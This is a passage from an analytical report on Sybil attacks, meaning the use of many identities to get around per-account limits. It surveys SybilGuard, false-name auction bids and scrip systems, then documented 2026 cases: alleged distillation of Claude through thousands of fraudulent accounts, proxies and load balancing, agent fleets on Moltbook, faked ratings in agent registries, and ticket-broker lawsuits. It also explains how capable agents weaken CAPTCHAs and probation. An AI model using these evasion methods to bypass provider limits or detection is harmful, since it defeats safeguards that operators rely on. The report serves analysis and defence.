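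Resource tests are also limited by the gap between the richest attacker and the poorest honest user. In the purchasing company's case, a fee would also apply to legitimate agents. To deter an employee who gains $10 by adding an agent, the fee must exceed $10, so a company with an honest need for forty agents would pay more than $400.

### Using trust between people

In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) tried to replace the authority with a social network in which each link represents two people who trust one another in real life. An attacker can invent any number of identities and link them together, but each link to the honest part of the network, called an attack edge, requires winning someone's trust. A large group of false identities may therefore have only a few links to everyone else.

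To use this, each participant sends out a route that wanders through the network for a fixed number of steps. A participant accepts a stranger if their routes cross and the stranger has registered at the crossing. Every participant decides in advance which outgoing link follows each incoming one, so two routes that arrive along the same link follow the same path from then on. Routes from false identities must cross an attack edge to reach the honest region. Those that cross the same edge merge there, so only a limited number of identities can register, however many the attacker invents.

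In a simulated network of a million honest users, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 false identities per attack edge (a trust link between the attacker and an honest user), and it lost its guarantee beyond about 15,000 edges. A successor, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, accepted about ten per edge and kept its guarantee up to about 100,000 edges. An attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber the honest users under SybilLimit, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

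Both methods assume that the honest network is "fast mixing", meaning that a random route soon becomes equally likely to end on any link, wherever it started. If only a few links connect a group of honest users to the rest of the network, that group can look like a crowd of false identities. Yu and colleagues tested data from two social networking sites and a database of computer science publications, and found that routes of 10 to 20 steps mixed well.

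The assumption about attack edges is more doubtful. On many social networks, a link shows only that someone accepted a request, perhaps from a stranger. If every false identity can obtain even one such link, the number of attack edges grows as fast as the number of identities, and an allowance of ten identities per edge excludes nobody. The guarantee therefore depends on links being hard to form. Links between AI agents usually aren't, since two agents may be able to exchange messages just because their software is compatible. Some related methods restrict how much can pass over each link instead of trying to identify false participants.

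### False names in an auction

Economists reached a similar result by asking whether a rule could make extra names useless without detecting them. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002; published in a journal in 2004) studied auctions in which people can bid on combinations of goods.

The standard design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, gives the goods to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. If each person bids under only one name, nobody can gain by misstating what the goods are worth to them.

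Suppose two items are for sale. Ann values each at $7 and both at $14. Bob wants only the pair, which is worth $12 to him. Ann wins both. Without her, Bob would have received $12 of value, so she pays $12.

Now Ann bids under two names, offering $7 for one item under each. Both bids win. Without the first bid, Bob would win and the other bidders would receive $12 of value. With it, they receive $7, the value of the item won by the second bid. Ann therefore pays the $5 difference for the first item. She also pays $5 for the second, so she gets the same goods for $10. Her two bids look exactly like those of two separate people who each want one item, and $5 each would have been the correct price for two such people.

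Yokoo and colleagues proved that redesigning the auction cannot fully solve this. No auction can always award the goods to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name everyone's best choice. The same numbers show why:

- If two separate people each want one item at $7, they should beat Bob. Either would still win after claiming a value just above $5, so the auction cannot charge either of them more than about $5 without rewarding understatement.
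- Ann can pose as those two people and pay about $10. To remove her reason to do so, the auction must charge her no more than about $10 when she uses one name.
- Suppose Ann's true values are $5.50 per item, or $11 for both. Bob should win with $12. But Ann can claim $7 per item, win both and pay about $10, so the auction now rewards her for exaggerating.

The standard auction is safe in some cases, such as a sale of identical units in which no bidder values an additional unit more than the previous one. Ann's trick works because Bob values the pair but neither item alone. Designers can also give up some efficiency for safety. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents an auction that withstands false names but doesn't guarantee the best allocation. In simulations it still did better than always selling everything as one bundle.

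### When extra names stop paying

In some systems, each additional identity brings less benefit than the last. In a scrip system, for example, participants earn tokens by doing work for others and spend them to have work done. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) showed that extra identities help because the system is more likely to choose someone who is on the list of volunteers several times. If identities are free, creating as many as possible is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

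Their formula also shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. Let *r* be a participant's chance of earning a token divided by its chance of needing to spend one. If it stops volunteering once it holds *k* tokens, it can pay for a fraction *(r − r^(k+1))/(1 − r^(k+1))* of its requests, or *k/(k + 1)* when *r* is 1. Suppose *k* is 5, a single identity gives an *r* of 0.25, and *r* grows in proportion to the number of identities:

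| Identities | *r* | Requests it can pay for | Gain per added identity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | |
| 2 | 0.5 | 49% | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 83% | 17 |
| 8 | 2 | 98% | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 99.9% | 0.2 |

A small charge per identity would keep most people from creating more than a handful. Kash and colleagues concluded that modest charges may be enough to deter typical users, although they recommended acting early. As more people create extra identities, those with only one get less work and have a stronger reason to copy them. In some cases, a few people with many identities can make the group better off, but extra identities can also lead everyone to stop providing service.

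This result about modest costs doesn't apply to most per-agent limits. A scrip user stops benefiting from extra identities once it can pay for all its requests, but under a spending limit of $500 per agent, the fortieth agent adds another $500, just as the second did.

The 2026 lemma in *Deliberative Curation* also allows false identities to add influence in proportion to their number. The paper supports the lemma with a sketch rather than a formal proof. Each false identity would have to earn a good record with honest reviewers, or win trust that traces back to agents endorsed by an administrator, to get more than a newcomer's minimum voting weight.

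If a newcomer has a weight of 0.05 and a trusted agent has a weight of 1, 20 newcomers together have as much weight as one trusted agent. The paper warns that because agent identities cost almost nothing, an attacker could create enough of them to outweigh legitimate trusted agents, and that a waiting period would only delay a patient attacker. The protocol also caps the weight of any one agent, but the paper acknowledges that someone can get around this by dividing influence among several identities. It recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging operators for registration. Its simulations use a fixed population of 100 agents, so they don't test what happens when an attacker keeps adding more.

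### A declared fleet is not a disguise

Douceur's attacker pretends to be many separate entities, but the purchasing company's forty agents may not involve any pretence. They are forty separate running processes, and the company can name them and tell its suppliers that it owns them. If a supplier gave all forty a computational puzzle at the same instant, and each had its own rented computing power, all forty would pass without any deception. The $500 per-agent limit would still allow $20,000 in total.

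The resource test correctly counts forty sets of resources, but the spending limit is meant to protect one company from one large loss. In Sybil research, the thing to count is usually the entity behind an identity. With agents, someone must first decide what that entity is, and the running process is often the wrong choice.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that falls between the two cases. An adversary registers a swarm of agents, each with a valid identity, and copies the underlying model at negligible cost. Checking that each credential is genuine would not stop the swarm. The paper's framework links every agent's actions to a responsible human, which is closer to what a limit requires. But those humans sign in through existing identity systems, so a per-human limit would be only as reliable as those systems are at preventing one person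 from registering twice.

The impossibility result applies less widely than the arithmetic of *N × L* because it concerns strangers with no central authority. A company that runs its own agents is their central authority, since it starts each one and can add up what they spend. Douceur's paper doesn't rule out enforcing one $500 budget across them. An AI service is in a similar position with agents under one account. It faces Douceur's problem when it must decide whether two accounts belong to the same customer, and then it needs evidence from outside its own records.

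A company may have good reasons to run forty agents, such as having forty warehouses. Deleting 39 of them, as a forum might do if it found one person behind forty accounts, would make no sense. If the company declares that it runs all forty, the service only has to combine their totals.

The right count also depends on the purpose of the rule. Suppose three companies each run one agent, and all three agents use the same model. For a spending limit, they count as three customers. But if all three check a document, their judgments may be worth much less than three independent opinions, because they are correlated. Redundancy can therefore fail in the way Douceur feared even when every identity is honest and has a different owner.

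### Tests built for humans

Many services keep the number of accounts down by requiring human effort to create one. The best-known example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Yu and colleagues considered CAPTCHAs weak protection long before language-model agents existed, because attackers could get other people to solve them. An agent that can solve CAPTCHAs itself removes the need for those people, so each puzzle takes a little computing time instead of human attention.

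The other defences depend on different scarce things, so a capable agent affects them unevenly:

| Defence | What it relies on being scarce | Effect of an agent that can pass as human |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA or lengthy registration | Human attention | Loses most of its force |
| Probation for newcomers | Time and good behaviour | Weakens, since agents can build up many records in parallel |
| Social links | Trust from real people | Weakens if agents can win that trust in conversation |
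| Computational puzzle | Computing power | Little change, because it never tested for humans |
| Entry fee | Money | Little change in the fee, though each account may become more useful |
| Certificate from an authority | One certificate per person | Depends on what the authority checks |

Probation is a weaker deterrent when agents write the contributions. A person who maintains forty convincing accounts without agents has to write forty sets of contributions, and this labour probably deterred more people than the formal rules did. Agents remove most of that labour, though the waiting time remains.

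A certificate can fail for the same reason as a CAPTCHA if the authority issues it after an online form and a short conversation. It is more reliable if the authority ties it to something harder to copy than software, such as an existing record that distinguishes the person from everyone else. The fee and the puzzle still work largely because they don't depend on telling humans from machines, but they favour whoever has the most money or computing power.

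## What has been documented on AI services and among AI agents?

In 2026, researchers and companies published measurements from three places where one party could hold many identities. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its Claude service. The security firm Wiz compared the number of agents with the number of owners on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Academics studied blockchain registries in which AI agents collect ratings. Only the Claude accounts clearly served to get around a provider's restrictions, which included more than usage limits, so calling all three cases Sybil attacks would obscure this difference.

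### Fraudulent accounts on Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. They allegedly used distillation, which trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and does not sell access to it in China.

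| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Anthropic's grounds for naming the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
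| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use, coordination of agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Agents under one Claude account share its allowance, so the laboratories needed more accounts to multiply it.

The campaigns' 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A program sending 60 requests a minute would reach that number in about 11 minutes. If the campaigns had divided their work evenly and Anthropic had reviewed every account with more than 5,000 exchanges, it would have reviewed many honest customers and none of the campaigns' accounts. A threshold low enough to catch an account with 670 exchanges would also catch a great many ordinary businesses.

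The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between laboratories, however. Anthropic attributes "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot, which implies between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges per account. A threshold of 5,000 might have flagged some of those accounts. The other two laboratories would have averaged roughly 560 exchanges per account. Anthropic gives no start and end dates for the campaigns, so these totals can't be converted into daily rates. If the average account across all three laboratories was active for a month, it had about 22 exchanges a day.

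A higher request quota was probably not the main benefit of having so many accounts. At 60 requests a minute, a single account running day and night could send 16 million requests in about six months. Limits on text tokens and spending would slow it down, but hardly enough to require 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's description suggests other reasons. The laboratories could not buy access openly from China, and a large pool of accounts kept working when Anthropic banned some. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also saw signs of "load balancing", which spreads requests across accounts to increase throughput and avoid detection.

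Much of this access came through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It also carried requests from unrelated customers, so its accounts were not all used for one laboratory's work. Anthropic does not state how many of these accounts are among the 24,000.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which revealed patterns that no single account's record would show. In its example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. The prompt looks innocent on its own, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

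Anthropic can count exchanges directly from its own logs, but it has to infer that separate accounts acted together, and identifying the laboratory behind them requires further inference. Anthropic reports high confidence in all three attributions and says that industry partners corroborated some of them. It also reports that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. This is consistent with central control, although ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

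Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, but it did not publish the underlying logs, so the public cannot independently check its figures. The laboratories it accused are its competitors, and in the same post it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported no reply from DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot to CNN's requests for comment. Liu also reported that OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies earlier that month, in a memo to a US House committee.

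### Later accusations and a denial

Anthropic addressed the subject again in a September threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a Reuters story in ThePrint, Anthropic named seven laboratories in China and attributed the largest campaign to operators it linked to Alibaba.

A single account may reveal little when activity is spread across thousands of them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relied partly on Bloomberg, described Moonshot forwarding questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day stretch. If spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests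 per account per day. The questions would often have looked ordinary too, because real people had written them.

Anthropic put Moonshot's total at more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. If all of them went through those 5,380 accounts, each account averaged about 4,300 exchanges, or 46 a day. That is well above February's overall average but modest for a business customer.

The US government made broader accusations the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

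The advisory is more directly relevant to quotas than Anthropic's February post. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory found pools of premium accounts spreading requests to avoid usage limits. The advisory's warning signs include new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use, and use that continues around the clock. In those cases, each account uses its whole allowance, so the total approaches *N × L*.

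A flat subscription fee encourages sharing, since an account that uses its full allowance costs no more than an idle one. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the firms saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A service can't identify a shared subscription just because it reaches its limit quickly, since one heavy user can do the same.

With the advisory, the accusations no longer come only from Anthropic. But the advisory may not be fully independent evidence, because the agencies could have drawn on information from the same AI companies.

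China's Ministry of Commerce denied the broader charge when responding to claims about Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July 2026. It said the US accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry did not address the February figures or mention fraudulent accounts.

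### Agents and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. Within days it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January, researchers at Wiz found that a configuration error had left the site's database open to anyone. The figure of about 17,000 human owners mentioned earlier comes from that database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* calculates a ratio of 88 agents per owner.

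Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person running a simple script. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of registered agents had passed 1.6 million.

The evidence for a large gap is good, because Wiz read both numbers from the site's own records. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same configuration error. Wiz deleted the data after its review, so others can't repeat the count from its copy. The meaning of the 88-to-1 ratio is less certain, for several reasons:

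- It is a mean. A handful of owners with enormous fleets could produce it even if most owners had one agent each.
- Linking an agent to a human was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Some of the agents may therefore have belonged to people who never appeared among the 17,000 owners, which would make the true ratio lower.
- One person could hold several owner accounts, which would make it higher. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that owned Moltbook agents. Nearly 31% of them had no followers, which suggests that some existed only for this purpose.

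*The Moltbook Illusion* also found signs of bulk registration. Among 22,020 agents from its first observation period, 31% belonged to groups of three or more whose names were identical apart from a number or a common ending. Shared names are weak evidence of a shared owner, since unrelated people may all pick an obvious name such as "Gpt" (125 agents). Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the largest group, 167 agents called "coalition_node".

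Many agents registered on Moltbook seem to have done nothing visible. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected posts and comments from 27 January to 29 March and identified 175,036 distinct agents. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* shows the site advertising more than 2.8 million registered agents. On those figures, about one in sixteen had written a post or comment that the researchers could find. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the site limited how many comments they could retrieve.

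Moltbook completed four rounds of database fixes in just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The fixes closed off private data and stopped outsiders from editing posts. None of the fixes that Wiz lists limited how many agents an owner could have or how fast they could be registered, and the advertised number of agents kept growing.

Later accounts differ on whether the site checked its members. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* describes a limit of about 100 requests per minute on the interface its researchers used, but no verification that agents were genuine. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that Moltbook had agent verification during the study's observation period, and that people bypassed it to run high-volume spam campaigns. The two studies may describe different checks. Either way, a test that keeps humans out would not have changed the ratio much, because someone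 with 88 working agents could pass it 88 times.

Wiz attributed the inflated total to the immaturity of such sites. Moltbook had set no limit on agents per owner, so an owner who registered hundreds was not evading a limit. The mistake was treating the number of agents as the number of independent participants. Owners with many agents could also distort the site's rankings, because agents vote on posts and an owner with 88 agents could cast 88 votes. The 88-to-1 ratio of agents to owners does not show how many owners cast multiple votes.

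### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents. The registries are stored on blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read and no single party controls. People list agents in one registry and rate them in another, so that an agent choosing a supplier can look up the supplier's reputation.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every agent registration and rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch until 13 May 2026. The data include more than 173,000 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description and a declared service.

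The only rule the rating registry enforces about who may rate an agent is that its registered owner or operator may not. But the rule applies to addresses, the blockchain equivalent of accounts, and anyone can create more of them. Reviewers don't have to prove that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that they had.

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be acting together by tracing who first funded each reviewer's address. Submitting a rating costs a small fee, so somebody must send currency to a new address before it can submit one, and the ledger records the first sender. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, the researchers put B and C in one group under A. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one. They did not count funding from smart contracts,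 which are programs that run on the blockchain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

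The percentage for BNB Smart Chain represents only 45 addresses, but they wrote nearly all the ratings there.

The method detects a shared source of funds, which can have an innocent explanation. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay out withdrawals from an ordinary address, so two strangers who bought their first currency from the same exchange could appear to be connected. So could users whose first fees were paid by the same company. The study describes a comparable arrangement for registrations, in which an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and then transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. One party set up the identities but did not keep control of most of them. The method can also miss reviewers who coordinate without a shared funder.

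The reviewers' behaviour partly supports the flags. In the largest groups, reviewers moved through long series of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinions. The evidence is strongest for those groups and doesn't extend to every flagged reviewer. The paper's abstract states that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but *AgentValve*, the payment protocol designed as a remedy, describes them as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns", a more cautious wording that fits the evidence better.

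The flagged ratings did not always improve an agent's reputation. Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ratings for agents that also had other ratings. The flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Lower scores would not help someone promote their own agents. Most ratings on BNB Smart Chain fell between 70 and 80 and had repetitive labels, which may mean that an automated service was rating agents in bulk.

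*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a separate study, found that 79% of all feedback was on Base, almost exactly the share in Xiong and colleagues' data. The two studies differ on how many agents each blockchain has, but their agreement on feedback supports the finding that ratings are concentrated on Base. It does not help identify which reviewers were coordinating.

### What it costs to move a score

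The costs in the table depend less on extra identities than they might seem to. Xiong and colleagues used 90 out of 100 as an example of a score at which others would trust an agent. If ratings are capped at 100, an agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* needs *n(90 − m)/10* more perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise its average to 90. An agent with four ratings averaging 88 needs one. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 needs 20, which would cost about 5 cents on Base.

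Most agents have only a few ratings, so the median agent on each blockchain needs one perfect rating to reach 90, and the median cost is the fee for that rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer perfect ratings.

The actual registry is easier to manipulate than the one in this calculation. It doesn't restrict ratings to 0 to 100, so one extreme rating can outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. A reviewer may also rate the same agent repeatedly, and one on Base did so 1,181 times. A single address is therefore enough to change a score. If the registry capped each rating and accepted only one per reviewer, extra addresses would become much more useful, because a Sybil attack could use them to get around the per-reviewer limit.

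So far, little money depends on these scores. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median amount received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. Even $0.70 is 259 times the median cost of changing a score, so manipulation could be profitable. But the study did not establish that anyone had lost money because of a changed score.

### Access, membership and influence

An extra identity added something different in each case, which affects what kind of limit would help.

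| | Claude | Moltbook | ERC-8004 registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What another identity added | More access to the model, and a spare in case of a ban | One more member in the advertised total | Another reviewer to influence an agent's score |
| Rule at issue | Usage limits, a regional restriction and a ban on distillation | No rule on the number of agents per owner | Owners and operators may not rate their own agents |
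| Evidence that identities belonged together | Shared payments, timing and request metadata | Ownership records in the site's database | The first funder of each address |
| Can outsiders check it? | No, the logs are private | Only in part, from public profiles and posts | Yes, the ledger is public |

The laboratories behind the Claude campaigns most resemble ticket brokers who buy through many accounts, because both wanted more of something the seller restricted. As in the purchasing example, lower limits per account would have hurt ordinary customers most. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for some types of accounts and building tools to detect coordination across accounts.

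Moltbook could have made its advertised number of agents more meaningful by publishing the number of owners beside it, while still letting people run large fleets. A limit on total activity would not have done this. If the site wanted votes to represent separate people, it would have had to count votes by owner and check that owners were distinct.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence in the ERC-8004 registries by principal instead of by address, and suggest grouping reviewers by funding source or verified identity. Grouping by funding would need no central authority, but it would still produce the method's false positives, so strangers who used the same exchange might have to share one reviewer's influence. That may be tolerable for a rating, since each of them would lose only a little influence. On a service like Claude, an honest customer could lose their account through the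 same mistake.

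## How does the law treat activity split across accounts?

US law has dealt for decades with when to treat several accounts as one, because people also split ticket purchases, cash deposits and commodity trades. Ticket law mostly leaves it to the ticket seller to decide whose purchases to add together. Banking law requires a bank to add up the cash transactions it knows one person has made in a day, and separately makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. Commodity law counts together everything one trader owns or controls, regardless of the trader's reasons for using several accounts.

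### A ban on getting around the seller's controls

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Better Online Ticket Sales Act (BOTS Act), which Congress passed in 2016. The Act forbids anyone to circumvent a technological control that a ticket seller uses online to enforce its posted purchase limits or ordering rules. It also bars people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, had the ability to control it, or knew or should have known about it.

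The Act protects the ticket limit a seller has posted and backed with a technical measure. It does not set a limit itself or define who counts as one buyer. If a seller posts "six per customer" without explaining whether a company with fifty employees is one customer or fifty, the Act does not specify which.

That gap matters in the FTC's case against Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker that buys tickets from Ticketmaster and resells them. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert in March 2023, when the limit was six. At six tickets each, 49 accounts could buy 294, so every account could have stayed within the limit.

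The broker resold those tickets for $119,227 more than it had paid, or about $2,430 per account before staff and other costs. The FTC also alleges that the broker paid strangers $5 to set up an account and $5 to $20 each time the account received a presale code. On these figures, an account that cost at most about $25 for one concert brought in nearly a hundred times as much. An entry fee large enough to remove that profit would have kept out almost every ordinary fan.

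Ticketmaster's systems compared buyers' names, billing addresses, internet addresses and, from 2021, card numbers. The FTC alleges that the broker got around these checks by using fictitious names, thousands of card numbers and services that hid its internet addresses. The broker obtained more than 13,000 accounts in a little over three years. Between November 2022 and December 2023, it bought at least 379,776 tickets for nearly $57 million.

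The complaint also treats five affiliated companies as a "common enterprise" because they shared owners, officers, employees, offices and revenue. If the court agrees, each company is liable for what all five did.

### One company or 49 buyers?

Key Investment Group, a ticket broker, sued the FTC in July 2025, a month before the FTC sued it. In its *Complaint* (2025), the broker said that it uses no bots and that its employees wait in Ticketmaster's online queue like everyone else, type in their verification codes by hand, and never buy more tickets per account than Ticketmaster allows. The broker gave other reasons for having many accounts. For example, if a hacker breaks into one account, only the tickets in that account are at risk.

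Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025) quotes the broker accusing the FTC of applying ticket limits to a whole company instead of to each individual. The broker argued that on this reading, nearly every Fortune 500 company would be breaking the law, since their employees also buy tickets.

The argument has some merit when the buyers are real people. If fifty employees of a bank each buy six tickets for their families, few people would call that one purchase of 300. But it doesn't help much when the buyers are invented. Ticketmaster's policy required each account to belong to a unique individual and prohibited using several accounts to exceed a limit. Forty-nine accounts in made-up names do not belong to 49 individuals, so the broker would be over the limit whether it applies per company or per person.

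Accounts in the names of real employees, friends and relatives are harder to classify. Each is in a different person's name, but the FTC alleges that the broker used them for its own purchases. That would make them one buyer if buyers are counted by who decides what to buy, rather than by the name on the account.

The broker's claim that it stayed within the limit per account also looks doubtful for at least one concert. The FTC alleges that the broker used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen show with a limit of four. At four tickets each, those accounts could have bought only 1,108, so either some accounts exceeded the limit or Ticketmaster's website allowed more than the posted number. The Key Investment Group complaint cites an economic analysis that found compliance with posted limits in about 98% of cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegations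 unless the analysis counted each account separately.

Ticketmaster's staff did not apply the policy consistently. In February 2024, the broker wrote to customer support under a false name, admitted buying 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert with a limit of six, and asked to cancel them. The employee who replied said that the limit applied to each account, and that purchases through different accounts and cards were within the guidelines. The broker sent this message after learning that the FTC was investigating it, so the exchange is weak evidence of what the broker had believed earlier, but it does show how one Ticketmaster employee understood the limit.

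The broker also says that Ticketmaster sent it one check a week for everything it resold through all its accounts. If that is true, Ticketmaster could combine the accounts for payment while still counting them separately for the limit.

### The ruling of April 2026

The broker, Key Investment Group, asked the court to throw out the FTC's case. Its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the Act covers only people who use bots, and that Ticketmaster had known about and approved the broker's conduct since at least 2018. Chief Judge George L. Russell III refused to dismiss the case in a ruling filed on 29 April 2026.

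In a 2026 *Memorandum Opinion* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, Judge Russell noted that the Act applies to "any person" and that its operative text never mentions bots. He reasoned that people working together can cause the same harm as software. Two US senators, one of whom helped draft the Act, filed a brief supporting this reading. Russell also rejected the argument that the Act is too vague to enforce against someone who doesn't use bots.

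On this reading, a broker could not escape the Act by replacing software with employees, and presumably not by replacing employees with AI agents either, since a person would still be running the agents.

At this stage the judge had to assume that the FTC's factual claims were true, so he did not find that the broker had broken the law. He held that the Act applies regardless of how vigorously a seller enforces its policies. He left for later, as questions of fact, whether Ticketmaster condoned the broker's conduct and the broker's arguments about its use of multiple accounts. He did not decide whether a limit of six applies to a company as a whole or to each individual buyer.

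Russell at first let the broker's own suit against the FTC continue. On 9 June 2026 he reversed himself and dismissed it because the broker can raise its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case, according to Koenig (2026), *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*.

### Elite Events and REPS

The FTC settled a similar case against Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia broker, in July 2026. The FTC alleged that the company used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a six-ticket limit. The company had hundreds of people, many of them abroad, buying tickets. AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026) reported that the company and its executives neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

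The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets a penalty of $10,758,000. The defendants could not afford that and will pay $300,000, unless they are found to have lied about their finances.

The settlement also addresses how to count buyers, but only for this company. It doesn't determine how the law applies to anyone else. According to the FTC, the order forbids the defendants to use multiple accounts to get around ticket limits, or to pay for tickets from any card or bank account that isn't in one of the two owners' names. Ticket sellers would therefore see two buyers instead of hundreds.

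On 15 October 2026, the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a San Diego ticket broker, on the FTC's behalf (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Blog Updates (October 12-16, 2026)*, 2026). The government alleges that REPS has bought more than 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million from reselling them. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*, most of its account operators were in the Philippines, and they made small changes to names or addresses when a seller blocked a purchase. The limit for the Beyoncé concert was four to eight tickets per customer, according to Complex's *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

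| Concert | Broker | Posted limit | Accounts | Tickets bought | Accounts × limit | Resale gain per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, March 2023 | Key Investment Group | 6 | 49 | 273 | 294 | $2,433 |
| Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | Key Investment Group | 4 | 277 | 1,530 | 1,108 | $75 |
| Beyoncé, October 2023 | REPS | 4 to 8 | About 1,300 | 7,624 | 5,200 to 10,400 | About $641 |
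| Metallica, May 2025 | Elite Events | 6 | 75 | 277 | 450 | Not stated |

If these allegations are accurate, the brokers relied heavily on people to operate the accounts and respond when purchases failed. Their labour was part of the identity cost. An AI agent that could do the same work would lower that cost, which might make it profitable to split purchases across accounts even for concerts with much smaller markups.

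### A seller that gains from the evasion

Artists set the ticket limits. Ticketmaster posted them and ran the controls, but it also earned money from the brokers. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. The FTC alleges that a senior executive wrote in an internal email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who exceed ticket limits. Ticketmaster also offered brokers software that displays the tickets from all their accounts together. The FTC argues that this software let Ticketmaster see which brokers were over the limit.

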